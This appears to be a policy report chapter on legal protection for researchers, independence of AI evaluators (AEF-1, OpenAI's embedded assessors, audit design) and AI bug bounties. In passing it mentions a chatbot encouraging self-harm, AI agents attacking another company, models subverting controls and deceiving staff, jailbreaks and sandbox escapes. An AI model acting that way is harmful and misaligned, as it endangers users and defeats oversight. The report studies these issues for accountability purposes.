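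Before publishing, the researcher should ask the university to confirm in writing that the tests and the public warning are part of the researcher's job, and that it will pay legal costs through any appeal, including for a case abroad. They should also agree in writing on who decides whether to settle. A university might prefer to end a case cheaply by agreeing to an apology or a retraction that the researcher thinks is wrong, especially if the company funds research there.

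Data Colada's public appeal worked because three well-known professors faced a famous opponent in a case that many academics followed. A junior researcher with no audience might raise far less. Standing funds depend less on fame. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, set up in 2023, helps pay lawyers for people in legal trouble over good-faith security research. Someone who has found a behavioral flaw should ask whether their work qualifies.

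Early-dismissal laws target "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs). Under Indiana's law, for example, the defendant can file a special motion that pauses most discovery. The court then has 180 days to decide whether the lawsuit is about lawful speech on a matter of public interest. If it is, the defendant can recover legal costs.

Sanders got none of this. He mentioned Indiana's law in his formal answer to the lawsuit but never filed the special motion. When he won at summary judgment three years later and asked for his costs, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio held that he couldn't recover them because he hadn't followed the law's procedure. The Indiana law might not have applied to an Ohio claim anyway. A finder's lawyer should check for such a law as soon as a lawsuit arrives.

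There is no federal version, and federal courts disagree about how far to apply the state laws, so a company may gain an advantage by choosing where to sue. A federal law could give defendants the same early motion everywhere, which would have been useful to Schiffman.

### Protecting people from false accusations

Accused scientists have good reasons to want some limits on these protections. People can lose their jobs over an allegation long before anyone has tested it, and the accusers are sometimes wrong, as the Dutch team was about a few of its suspect papers. UKRIO found that the language of universities' misconduct policies stigmatizes both people under initial investigation and those who raise concerns.

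Defamation law may offer the accused little help, as the Croce case shows. A journalist's letter reported Sanders's argument that Croce was "knowingly engaging in scientific misconduct and fraud". The appeals court said that Sanders's evidence did not establish this, but it protected the statement as an opinion because he had given his reasons. This seems like the right rule for lawsuits, since otherwise few people would dare to draw conclusions from suspicious data. But it leaves the accused to answer a damaging claim in public, with no court to decide whether it is true.

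Gino also objects to the procedure, arguing that three of the four papers were too old for Harvard to investigate under its own time limit, and that experts on both sides disputed the timeline of computer files behind the finding on the fourth. Harvard adopted a new misconduct policy as it began looking into her work. Joun said the timing deserved scrutiny, but he found no proof that Harvard had designed the policy to target her.

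A false report about self-harm could ruin a small app maker and frighten users away from a product that helps them. Employers and defense funds can reduce this danger by requiring finders, as a condition of support, to keep the evidence, offer the company a chance to respond, separate observations from guesses about motive, and correct mistakes promptly. They should refuse to defend anyone who knowingly published a falsehood or demanded money for silence.

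Early-dismissal laws need a similar limit. A judge should let a case continue if the plaintiff produces real evidence of a false and damaging statement. Finders need this limit too, because a company may publish falsehoods about them, as Schiffman accused Splenda's maker of doing.

### When a lawyer's letter arrives

Suppose one of the three companies writes to the researcher on January 20, two days after the first warning, and demands that the researcher withdraw it. The researcher should not reply alone or post the letter online that day. The university's lawyers need to see the letter, and so does any insurer, since an insurance policy may require prompt notice. Those lawyers represent the university, so the researcher should also ask for an independent lawyer if the researcher's interests might differ from the university's.

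The researcher must keep every transcript, draft and message, including embarrassing ones, because deleting them could do more damage than their contents. Harvard has asked the court to penalize Gino for allegedly destroying or concealing evidence, and that request is still pending.

The reply should ask the company to identify each sentence it considers false and explain why. If the company shows that the researcher tested an old version of the chatbot or counted a conversation twice, the researcher should correct the warning publicly and quickly. If the company only repeats that the warning is unfair, the warning can stay up during the legal dispute.

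## Keeping invited evaluators independent of the company they assess

A company might respond to the researcher's warning by offering a contract, access to unreleased models and a look at its internal self-harm tests, which no outsider can see from an ordinary account. A researcher who accepts becomes an invited evaluator and has much less reason to fear a lawsuit. But the company now controls the evaluator's access, the next invitation and perhaps some of the evaluator's income, so it can influence a report without asking for changes.

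### Contract terms that limit a company's influence

An evaluator can assess only what the company provides. If the company dislikes the early results, it can refuse further requests or end the visit. The contract should therefore list the models, records and staff that the evaluator may use, and let the company end access early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach. The evaluator should also be free to publish a list of refused requests, so readers know what the evaluator could not test.

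Payment creates pressure even if nobody mentions it, because an evaluator with salaries to pay can't easily offend a large customer. The contract can fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the evaluator finds. Free services can create pressure too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has received free access and tokens (units of model use) from several AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

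The company's power to decide whether to invite an evaluator back is harder to limit. It could commit to several assessments over three years, but near the end of the third year the evaluator would face the same pressure to please the company. The problem is fully solved only if somebody other than the company chooses the evaluator.

Companies can also control what evaluators publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026). A better clause would give the company a fixed time to correct facts and remove specific kinds of secrets, and would let the evaluator say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

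Finally, a company can compromise an evaluator's independence by offering its staff jobs. A contract can require a *cooling-off period*, during which people who worked on the assessment may not join the company. Whistleblower laws are a poor substitute for these contract terms. Some cover contractors, but few address a company's decision not to invite an evaluator back.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

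The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for such arrangements on December 4, 2025, titled *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

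AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its rules on independence include these:

- The company whose system is under test must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Those disclosures must include any equity stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
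- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

The standard gives evaluators a common way to report the access and transparency conditions they worked under. This lets readers compare evaluations, which is difficult when each contract is private.

AEF-1 bans control by the tested company but handles most other conflicts of interest through disclosure. An evaluator with a serious conflict can therefore still comply by disclosing it.

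The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, asks for more. Several AI companies had just called for *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the company instead of testing from outside. The signatories set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and accepts no reward that depends on its findings.
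2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
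4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company should not punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after a critical report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

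The letter began with more than 100 signatories and now has more than 200, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, run organizations that would benefit from deeper access. Their interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and most of the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies. The biggest omission is that the signatories don't say who should provide the secure funding.

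They also want companies to keep expanding access for independent researchers. Otherwise, a company could cite its embedded evaluators as a reason to ban everyone else.

### What companies agreed to in autumn 2026

AI companies had long treated outside assessment as optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described it as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". But in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should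 test*).

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data so METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

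METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. METR therefore seems to have reached its own conclusions, which is an improvement on June, when it needed OpenAI's approval. But readers can't examine the evidence behind those conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

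On November 16, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected details about all four organizations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

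| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which rewards shape the model; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
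| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce published the most detailed terms. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

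These terms meet several of the forum's conditions but fall short of others. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the letter's list of critical interests. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible reasons, but a company could use the same power to exclude a known critic. Requiring written reasons for each refusal would make that harder. The published terms include no promise against retaliation.

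The biggest restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model deceived OpenAI's staff, the board committee would learn about it but the public would not. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in hiding how an unreleased model works, but a public report that Transluce found a serious problem wouldn't have to reveal those details.

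Under Apollo's contract, OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

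Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee outside a pre-approved group, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with doubts about a model may be reluctant to speak if the company has to know about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

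OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, so Altman has not yet fulfilled his September promise. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

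### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 standard misses conflicts that other fields routinely catch. He published the post on December 3, after people involved in the project answered an earlier post by pointing him to the standard.

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group. Their father's charity funds the group, and their father was invited to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers the evaluator a much better-paid job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

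His complaint about employment is convincing because AEF-1's question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. An evaluator who left last month or expects to join next month can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Citing METR's own process disclosures, he writes that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. If he describes the disclosures correctly, METR told readers about the job talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. That supports his criticism of the standard but weakens any suggestion that METR hid the conflict.

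A coauthor of Transluce's mental-health evaluation of GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and was listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety report on that model. Past consulting could make someone lenient toward a former client, or better at finding its mistakes. Readers need to know about the work to judge which is more likely.

OpenAI's announcement confirms that Goodfire is one of its assessors, but Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though he acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds the stake, that could give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI. AEF-1 would then require Goodfire to disclose the stake, but would not bar the assessment on that ground. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered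 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of another offer could give Goodfire a reason to be gentle with OpenAI.

Donors' investments create a less visible conflict of interest. An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on a foundation whose founder owns shares in one. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of those stakes. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking its major donors to declare their AI holdings and publishing the answers.

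AEF-1's checklist has no specific question about job offers, but its general rule requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a pending job offer surely qualifies. A careful evaluator would disclose the offer without being asked. But a checklist is most useful for people who are less careful, or who sincerely believe that a job offer won't affect them. The forum could fix this by asking about jobs, consulting and offers over the previous four years, and about the interests of close relatives.

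Bak-Coleman's examples show that conflicts exist, but they don't show that any of them changed a finding. As of December 5, the forum is not known to have replied publicly.

Disclosure can't solve the conflict of interest created by wanting future access. Every evaluator who hopes to be invited back has this conflict, so every report would include the same disclosure and readers would learn nothing from it. To remove the conflict, someone other than the company has to choose the evaluator.

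### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence for keeping evaluators independent comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private environmental auditor each year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who reported the plant's emissions to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

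Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. The other half, chosen at random, came under new ones:

- Each plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
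- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could neither bargain over it nor withhold it.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants after the auditors and repeated their measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for readings that closely matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

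Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that better incentives, rather than the selection of more honest auditors, caused the improvement.

The plants also cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the biggest cuts came at the plants that had polluted most. This matters because audits could become more accurate without making anyone safer.

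The experiment made all the changes at the plants together, so its results can't show how well a central pool would work without random assignment or repeat measurements.

### What would work for AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy because it works even with few evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that the leading companies would contribute to. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company and on philanthropy, which the article calls unpredictable and insufficient.

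The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. If it decided who received grants, an evaluator might worry about offending all its member companies at once. Those companies should therefore commit their contributions for several years and leave grant decisions to a board on which they have no seats.

Random assignment is harder because OpenAI's four assessors have different specialties, whereas one qualified auditor can measure a factory's emissions much as another can. Goodfire, for example, studies the inner workings of models and couldn't swap jobs with Transluce. A lottery might have only two or three candidates for each subject, and some would have conflicts of interest. Choosing randomly between two suitable evaluators would still weaken the company's control, and rotation could stop an evaluator from becoming dependent on one customer.

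Companies will also object to giving secrets to an evaluator they didn't choose, particularly one that works with their rivals. Security checks can address part of this concern. To reject an evaluator, a company should have to prove to an outside official that the evaluator poses a specific risk.

Repeat measurements work well for some AI tests. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 9 of 40 conversations, another team can run the same test on a saved copy of the model and see whether it gets a similar rate. An accuracy bonus could work for such tests, although it would need to allow for normal variation between runs. The bonus would make little sense for a judgment such as "the catastrophic risk is low", because nobody can measure the right answer afterward. Rewarding agreement with a second evaluator instead might lead both evaluators to give the conventional view.

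Gujarat also had a regulator with power over the plants, so the plants had a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. A more honest audit of an American AI company may not have a similar effect unless the evaluator can publish it or a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it. The Gujarat auditors invented results under financial pressure similar to what AI evaluators face, but there is no evidence of comparable fraud among the organizations assessing OpenAI and Anthropic.

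### Proposals for a lasting system

The Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 policy memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. A company would then have less control over an auditor's pay and over whether the auditor is invited back.

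The memo's fee system is voluntary, so a company that fears a bad audit could stay out. Congress or government buyers could make participation worthwhile, for instance by requiring a clearinghouse audit before an agency buys a model. A clearinghouse that assigns auditors could also give in to political pressure and favor a well-connected company, and the memo predicts that partisan influence over federal agencies will increase.

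*Accreditation* means that a recognized body certifies an evaluator's competence and independence and can withdraw that status. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an accreditation program with different levels and specialties. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could discipline weak auditors, including by revoking their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

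Accreditation stops a company from hiring an obviously unqualified friend as its auditor, but the company can still choose the most lenient accredited one. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting this with standard contract terms, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. When evaluators are scarce, however, strict requirements could exclude small groups and leave a few large ones with all the work.

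Their paper has more than 40 authors, including people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so its argument for more auditing comes partly from people whose organizations would do that auditing. These organizations also have direct experience of company contracts, which is a good reason to take the proposed terms seriously.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

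- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice as of January 2026. The authors recommend it as a starting point for developers of the most capable models.
- **AAL-2** involves more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **AAL-3** would take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and procedures, but it isn't yet feasible.
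- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The levels could stop a company from presenting a narrow test as a full inspection. But they measure only how deeply an auditor looked, and an auditor who depends on the company can have excellent access and still write a lenient report. The level should therefore appear beside a statement of who chose and paid the auditor.

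The EU already expects developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to involve external evaluators, under its AI Act and code of practice. In July 2026, the European AI Office presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clarification of the financial and management scores, and the office may still change its views.

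A score backed by a regulator could influence evaluators more than a voluntary checklist, because an evaluator with a low score would be less useful to a developer that has to demonstrate compliance. But a score doesn't give the evaluator another source of income, so it would work best alongside a pooled fund.

| Proposal | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Companies would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors | Companies could decline to join |
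| Common fund | Income would depend less on one company | The industry might control the grants |
| Accreditation | Companies couldn't use unqualified auditors | Companies could still choose among accredited ones |
| EU scores | A regulator would examine independence | The method isn't final |
| Assurance levels | Readers would know how deep an audit went | Depth doesn't guarantee independence |

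An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. OpenAI's first four embedded assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, and none examines whether a companion chatbot encourages self-harm. Brundage and colleagues list facilitating self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover.

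### Deciding whether to accept the company's offer

Suppose the university researcher receives the offer in late January, after the short warning and before the full paper is due on February 18. The researcher can accept and stay reasonably independent only if the contract doesn't restrict the existing work. It should include a sentence such as "Nothing in this agreement restricts the use or publication of information the researcher obtained before signing it."

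The safest arrangement is for the company to give the researcher access for a fixed period without paying them, while their university or an outside grant covers their time. The researcher should ask for data that an ordinary account can't provide, such as a count of real conversations in which the company's systems detected encouragement of self-harm. If the company refuses, the researcher should be able to publish the refusal.

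The other two companies could reasonably complain that a partner of their competitor is now judging them. The researcher should disclose the contract in the February paper and keep results from inside the company separate from the original comparison. A colleague who hasn't signed anything could run any new tests that compare the three chatbots. If the company insists on approving the paper, the researcher should decline the offer and keep testing as an ordinary customer.

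## Paying for flaws found

The university researcher has so far earned nothing from the transcripts, and many finders never earn anything. Outsiders who do get paid for a flaw are usually paid in one of three ways: a company pays for each valid report, a government shares money it has recovered from an institution that deceived it, or a funder pays for the time spent looking, regardless of what is found. How people are paid influences which flaws they look for, since few can afford months of unpaid testing.

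| | Per flaw | Share of recovery | Grant or salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, or a buyer of reports such as Mozilla's 0DIN | The dishonest institution, through the government | Foundations, public agencies, employers |
| What earns money | A valid report within scope | Evidence that a false claim cost the government money | A convincing plan |
| What it neglects | Flaws out of scope, and tests that find nothing | Harm that involves no public money | Accidental discoveries, and people without an institution |
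| How people can game it | Splitting one flaw into several reports, or exaggerating its severity | Staying silent while the loss grows | Promising too much, or avoiding results the funder would dislike |

### How a bug bounty sets scope, price and eligibility

Mozilla's 0DIN buys reports about flaws in other companies' AI models. 0DIN advises finders to begin with a short abstract that names the model and describes the flaw in general terms. Its staff say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much 0DIN would pay for it. The finder then decides whether to send the details. 0DIN tries to check a full report within two weeks and pays within 30 days of agreeing a contract with the finder. It contacts the company whose model has the flaw only after they have agreed the contract.

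The price depends mainly on the type of flaw. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $15,000 for extracting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), $2,500 for breaking out of the closed environment in which a model runs code, and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, which gets past a model's safety guardrails. The list price for extracting the weights, which would let someone copy the model, is at least 15 times the price for a jailbreak. A model's users might not share that ranking, even if its owner does.

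0DIN accepts only original, unpublished flaws that affect the latest generation of a model. Finders can stay anonymous in public, but they must show 0DIN government-issued photo ID before it pays them. Anyone with a business relationship with the product's maker is ineligible, so an invited evaluator can't sell 0DIN a report about a client's product.

Programs also need a rule for when more than one person reports the same flaw. For flaws of medium or higher severity, 0DIN splits the money among finders who report within seven days of the first report. Anthropic pays only the first person whose report it can reproduce, which rewards speed over careful measurement. Anthropic also pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single cause, so finders gain nothing by reporting them separately.

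Companies can abuse these rules too. Anthropic warns in its May 2026 rules that it will probably close reports about one kind of permission bypass in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. That is a fair reason not to pay, but a finder cannot check whether the company already knew about a particular flaw.

### What the current AI programs buy

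OpenAI's public safety bounty mainly covers agents. Its top award is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news digest from Briefly. OpenAI pays far more for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety tests, a reward it doubled to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants have to apply for this program and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement.

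Anthropic also divides its bounties this way. Its public program pays for flaws in code and infrastructure. A separate, invitation-only program offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). That round ended in May 2025, and Anthropic moved the participants to a successor program.

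Google's AI bounty pays a base award of up to $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that an outstanding submission can earn $30,000. Before launching the program in October 2025, Google had paid finders more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

| Program | What it pays for | Top payment | Publication | Behavioral flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Mainly flaws in agents | $7,500 | OpenAI's original 2023 bounty rules required permission | Case by case |
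| OpenAI biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement | No |
| Anthropic public bounty | Code and infrastructure | No maximum in the policy text | Only after written confirmation | No |
| Anthropic invited program | Universal jailbreaks for weapons | $25,000 in 2025 | Ask before joining | No |
| Google AI bounty | Security flaws and abuse | $30,000 | Check the current rules | No |
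| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models | $15,000 | Secret until 0DIN publishes, once a contract exists | Doubtful |

None of these programs clearly pays for reports of a chatbot that gradually starts encouraging self-harm. 0DIN's nearest category is a guardrail jailbreak, but the lonely young adult in the researcher's case never tried to get around a guardrail. OpenAI might pay if the researcher could propose a specific fix.

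Even a program that accepted behavioral flaws could exclude the worst ones by requiring them to occur too often. OpenAI requires a prompt injection against an agent to work at least half the time. In the researcher's tests, the chatbot agreed that the user was a burden in 55% of conversations and encouraged self-harm in 22.5%. Under a 50% rule, only the milder behavior would qualify. For harm that ordinary users encounter by accident, the company should consider how many people have such conversations as well as how often they go wrong.

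SecurityWeek reported that Google told finders a reward program is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes. This position has some merit, because a finder could run thousands of chats, submit the worst one and collect a reward for an output that occurred by chance. The company might also pay repeatedly for one tendency it can't fully remove.

A company could avoid both problems by paying for measurements of how often a model misbehaves instead of for transcripts. It would name a harmful behavior and set the number and length of the test conversations in advance. The first team to show that the behavior occurs at a rate above a stated threshold would earn the main award, and a second team could earn a smaller one for repeating the test. The company would then owe nothing more for that behavior until it released a new model.

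### What the work pays per hour

Suppose a finder spends 120 hours on a flaw, has a 25% chance that the company accepts the report, and would receive $5,000 if it does. The expected payment is $1,250, or about $10 an hour. If someone else reports the same flaw and the two split the award, the expected rate falls to about $5 an hour.

Bounties can pay little for the time people spend on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for a reward of up to $15,000. None found one. Even if one person had won the full amount, the group would have averaged no more than $5 an hour.

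A later public challenge was more generous. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat messages and replies. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $162 across all participants. Some of the others no doubt enjoyed the puzzle or learned something useful, but a bounty lets a company get a lot of searching done while paying only for success. People who need a steady income can't easily rely on bounties.

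ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays reviewers for checking scientific papers as well as for finding errors in them. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues launched it in 2024, modelled on bug bounties. A reviewer could earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential paper, plus up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious any errors were. The paper's authors also received a small fee for cooperating, and more if the reviewer found no serious errors.

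ERROR's fixed fee makes a careful check worthwhile for the reviewer even when the paper is sound. But the authors have to agree to the review and share their materials, which someone who invented the data is unlikely to do. The method would suit an AI company that wanted honest measurements of its own chatbot, but it would do little for an outsider testing a company that refused to cooperate.

### How AI changed the market for reports

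Bounties made sense when finding a flaw took a lot of skilled human time. The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, suggests that this has changed considerably. Its bounty led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000, according to The Stack. That is roughly $1,150 each, a low price for a confirmed vulnerability.

Curl also received polite, confident reports about flaws that a language model had made up, and the problem became intense during 2025 and early 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, examines one of these reports in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The supposedly flawed function did not exist, and the reported crash never happened. The sender had spent perhaps a minute on the report, but volunteers still had to investigate it. On February 1, 2026, curl ended its bounty and left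 HackerOne.

The project returned to HackerOne in March, without a bounty, because GitHub had not worked well enough for handling reports. By then, nearly all reports still came from people using AI, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, describes most as very good. Better AI models probably explain the improvement more than the end of the bounty does. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, including people who work on Firefox, for which Mozilla had kept its bounty.

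Good reports have turned out to be harder to deal with than bad ones. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that in May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Each can take hours or days to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but a plausible report about a real bug takes work even if the bug turns out to be harmless. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared and that all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received involved AI.

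Since October 26, curl has asked finders to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. More than 90% of submissions over the last few years were below high severity.

A scan by Anthropic gives the best measure of what AI now finds. The curl project had signed up for the company's scanning service for open-source software, and on November 5 it received one email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the facts backward, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

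Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities. Curl would have owed money for 41 mostly trivial findings if it had been paying a bounty for any real bug, and its volunteers would have had to argue over 36 borderline cases if the bounty had covered only vulnerabilities. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs still needed attention, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the program.

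On October 1, 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program paid between $100 and $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Money may partly explain why Google's experience differed from curl's. If one success can earn thousands of dollars and a failure costs nothing, people have a reason to submit many guesses. Google's separate AI bounty remains open.

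Mozilla still pays for flaws found in Firefox but now asks for more from each report. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) puts more weight on confirmed vulnerabilities and less on theoretical concerns. According to Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty for websites and online services has been closed since September 11 and should reopen in early 2027.

Paying people to check and fix flaws now makes more sense than paying them to find minor bugs. Google has encouraged finders to try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to code. A company could also pay volunteer maintainers for the hours they spend on reports from its automated tools. Large awards still make sense for hard problems such as universal jailbreaks, where a few skilled people have succeeded but most have failed.

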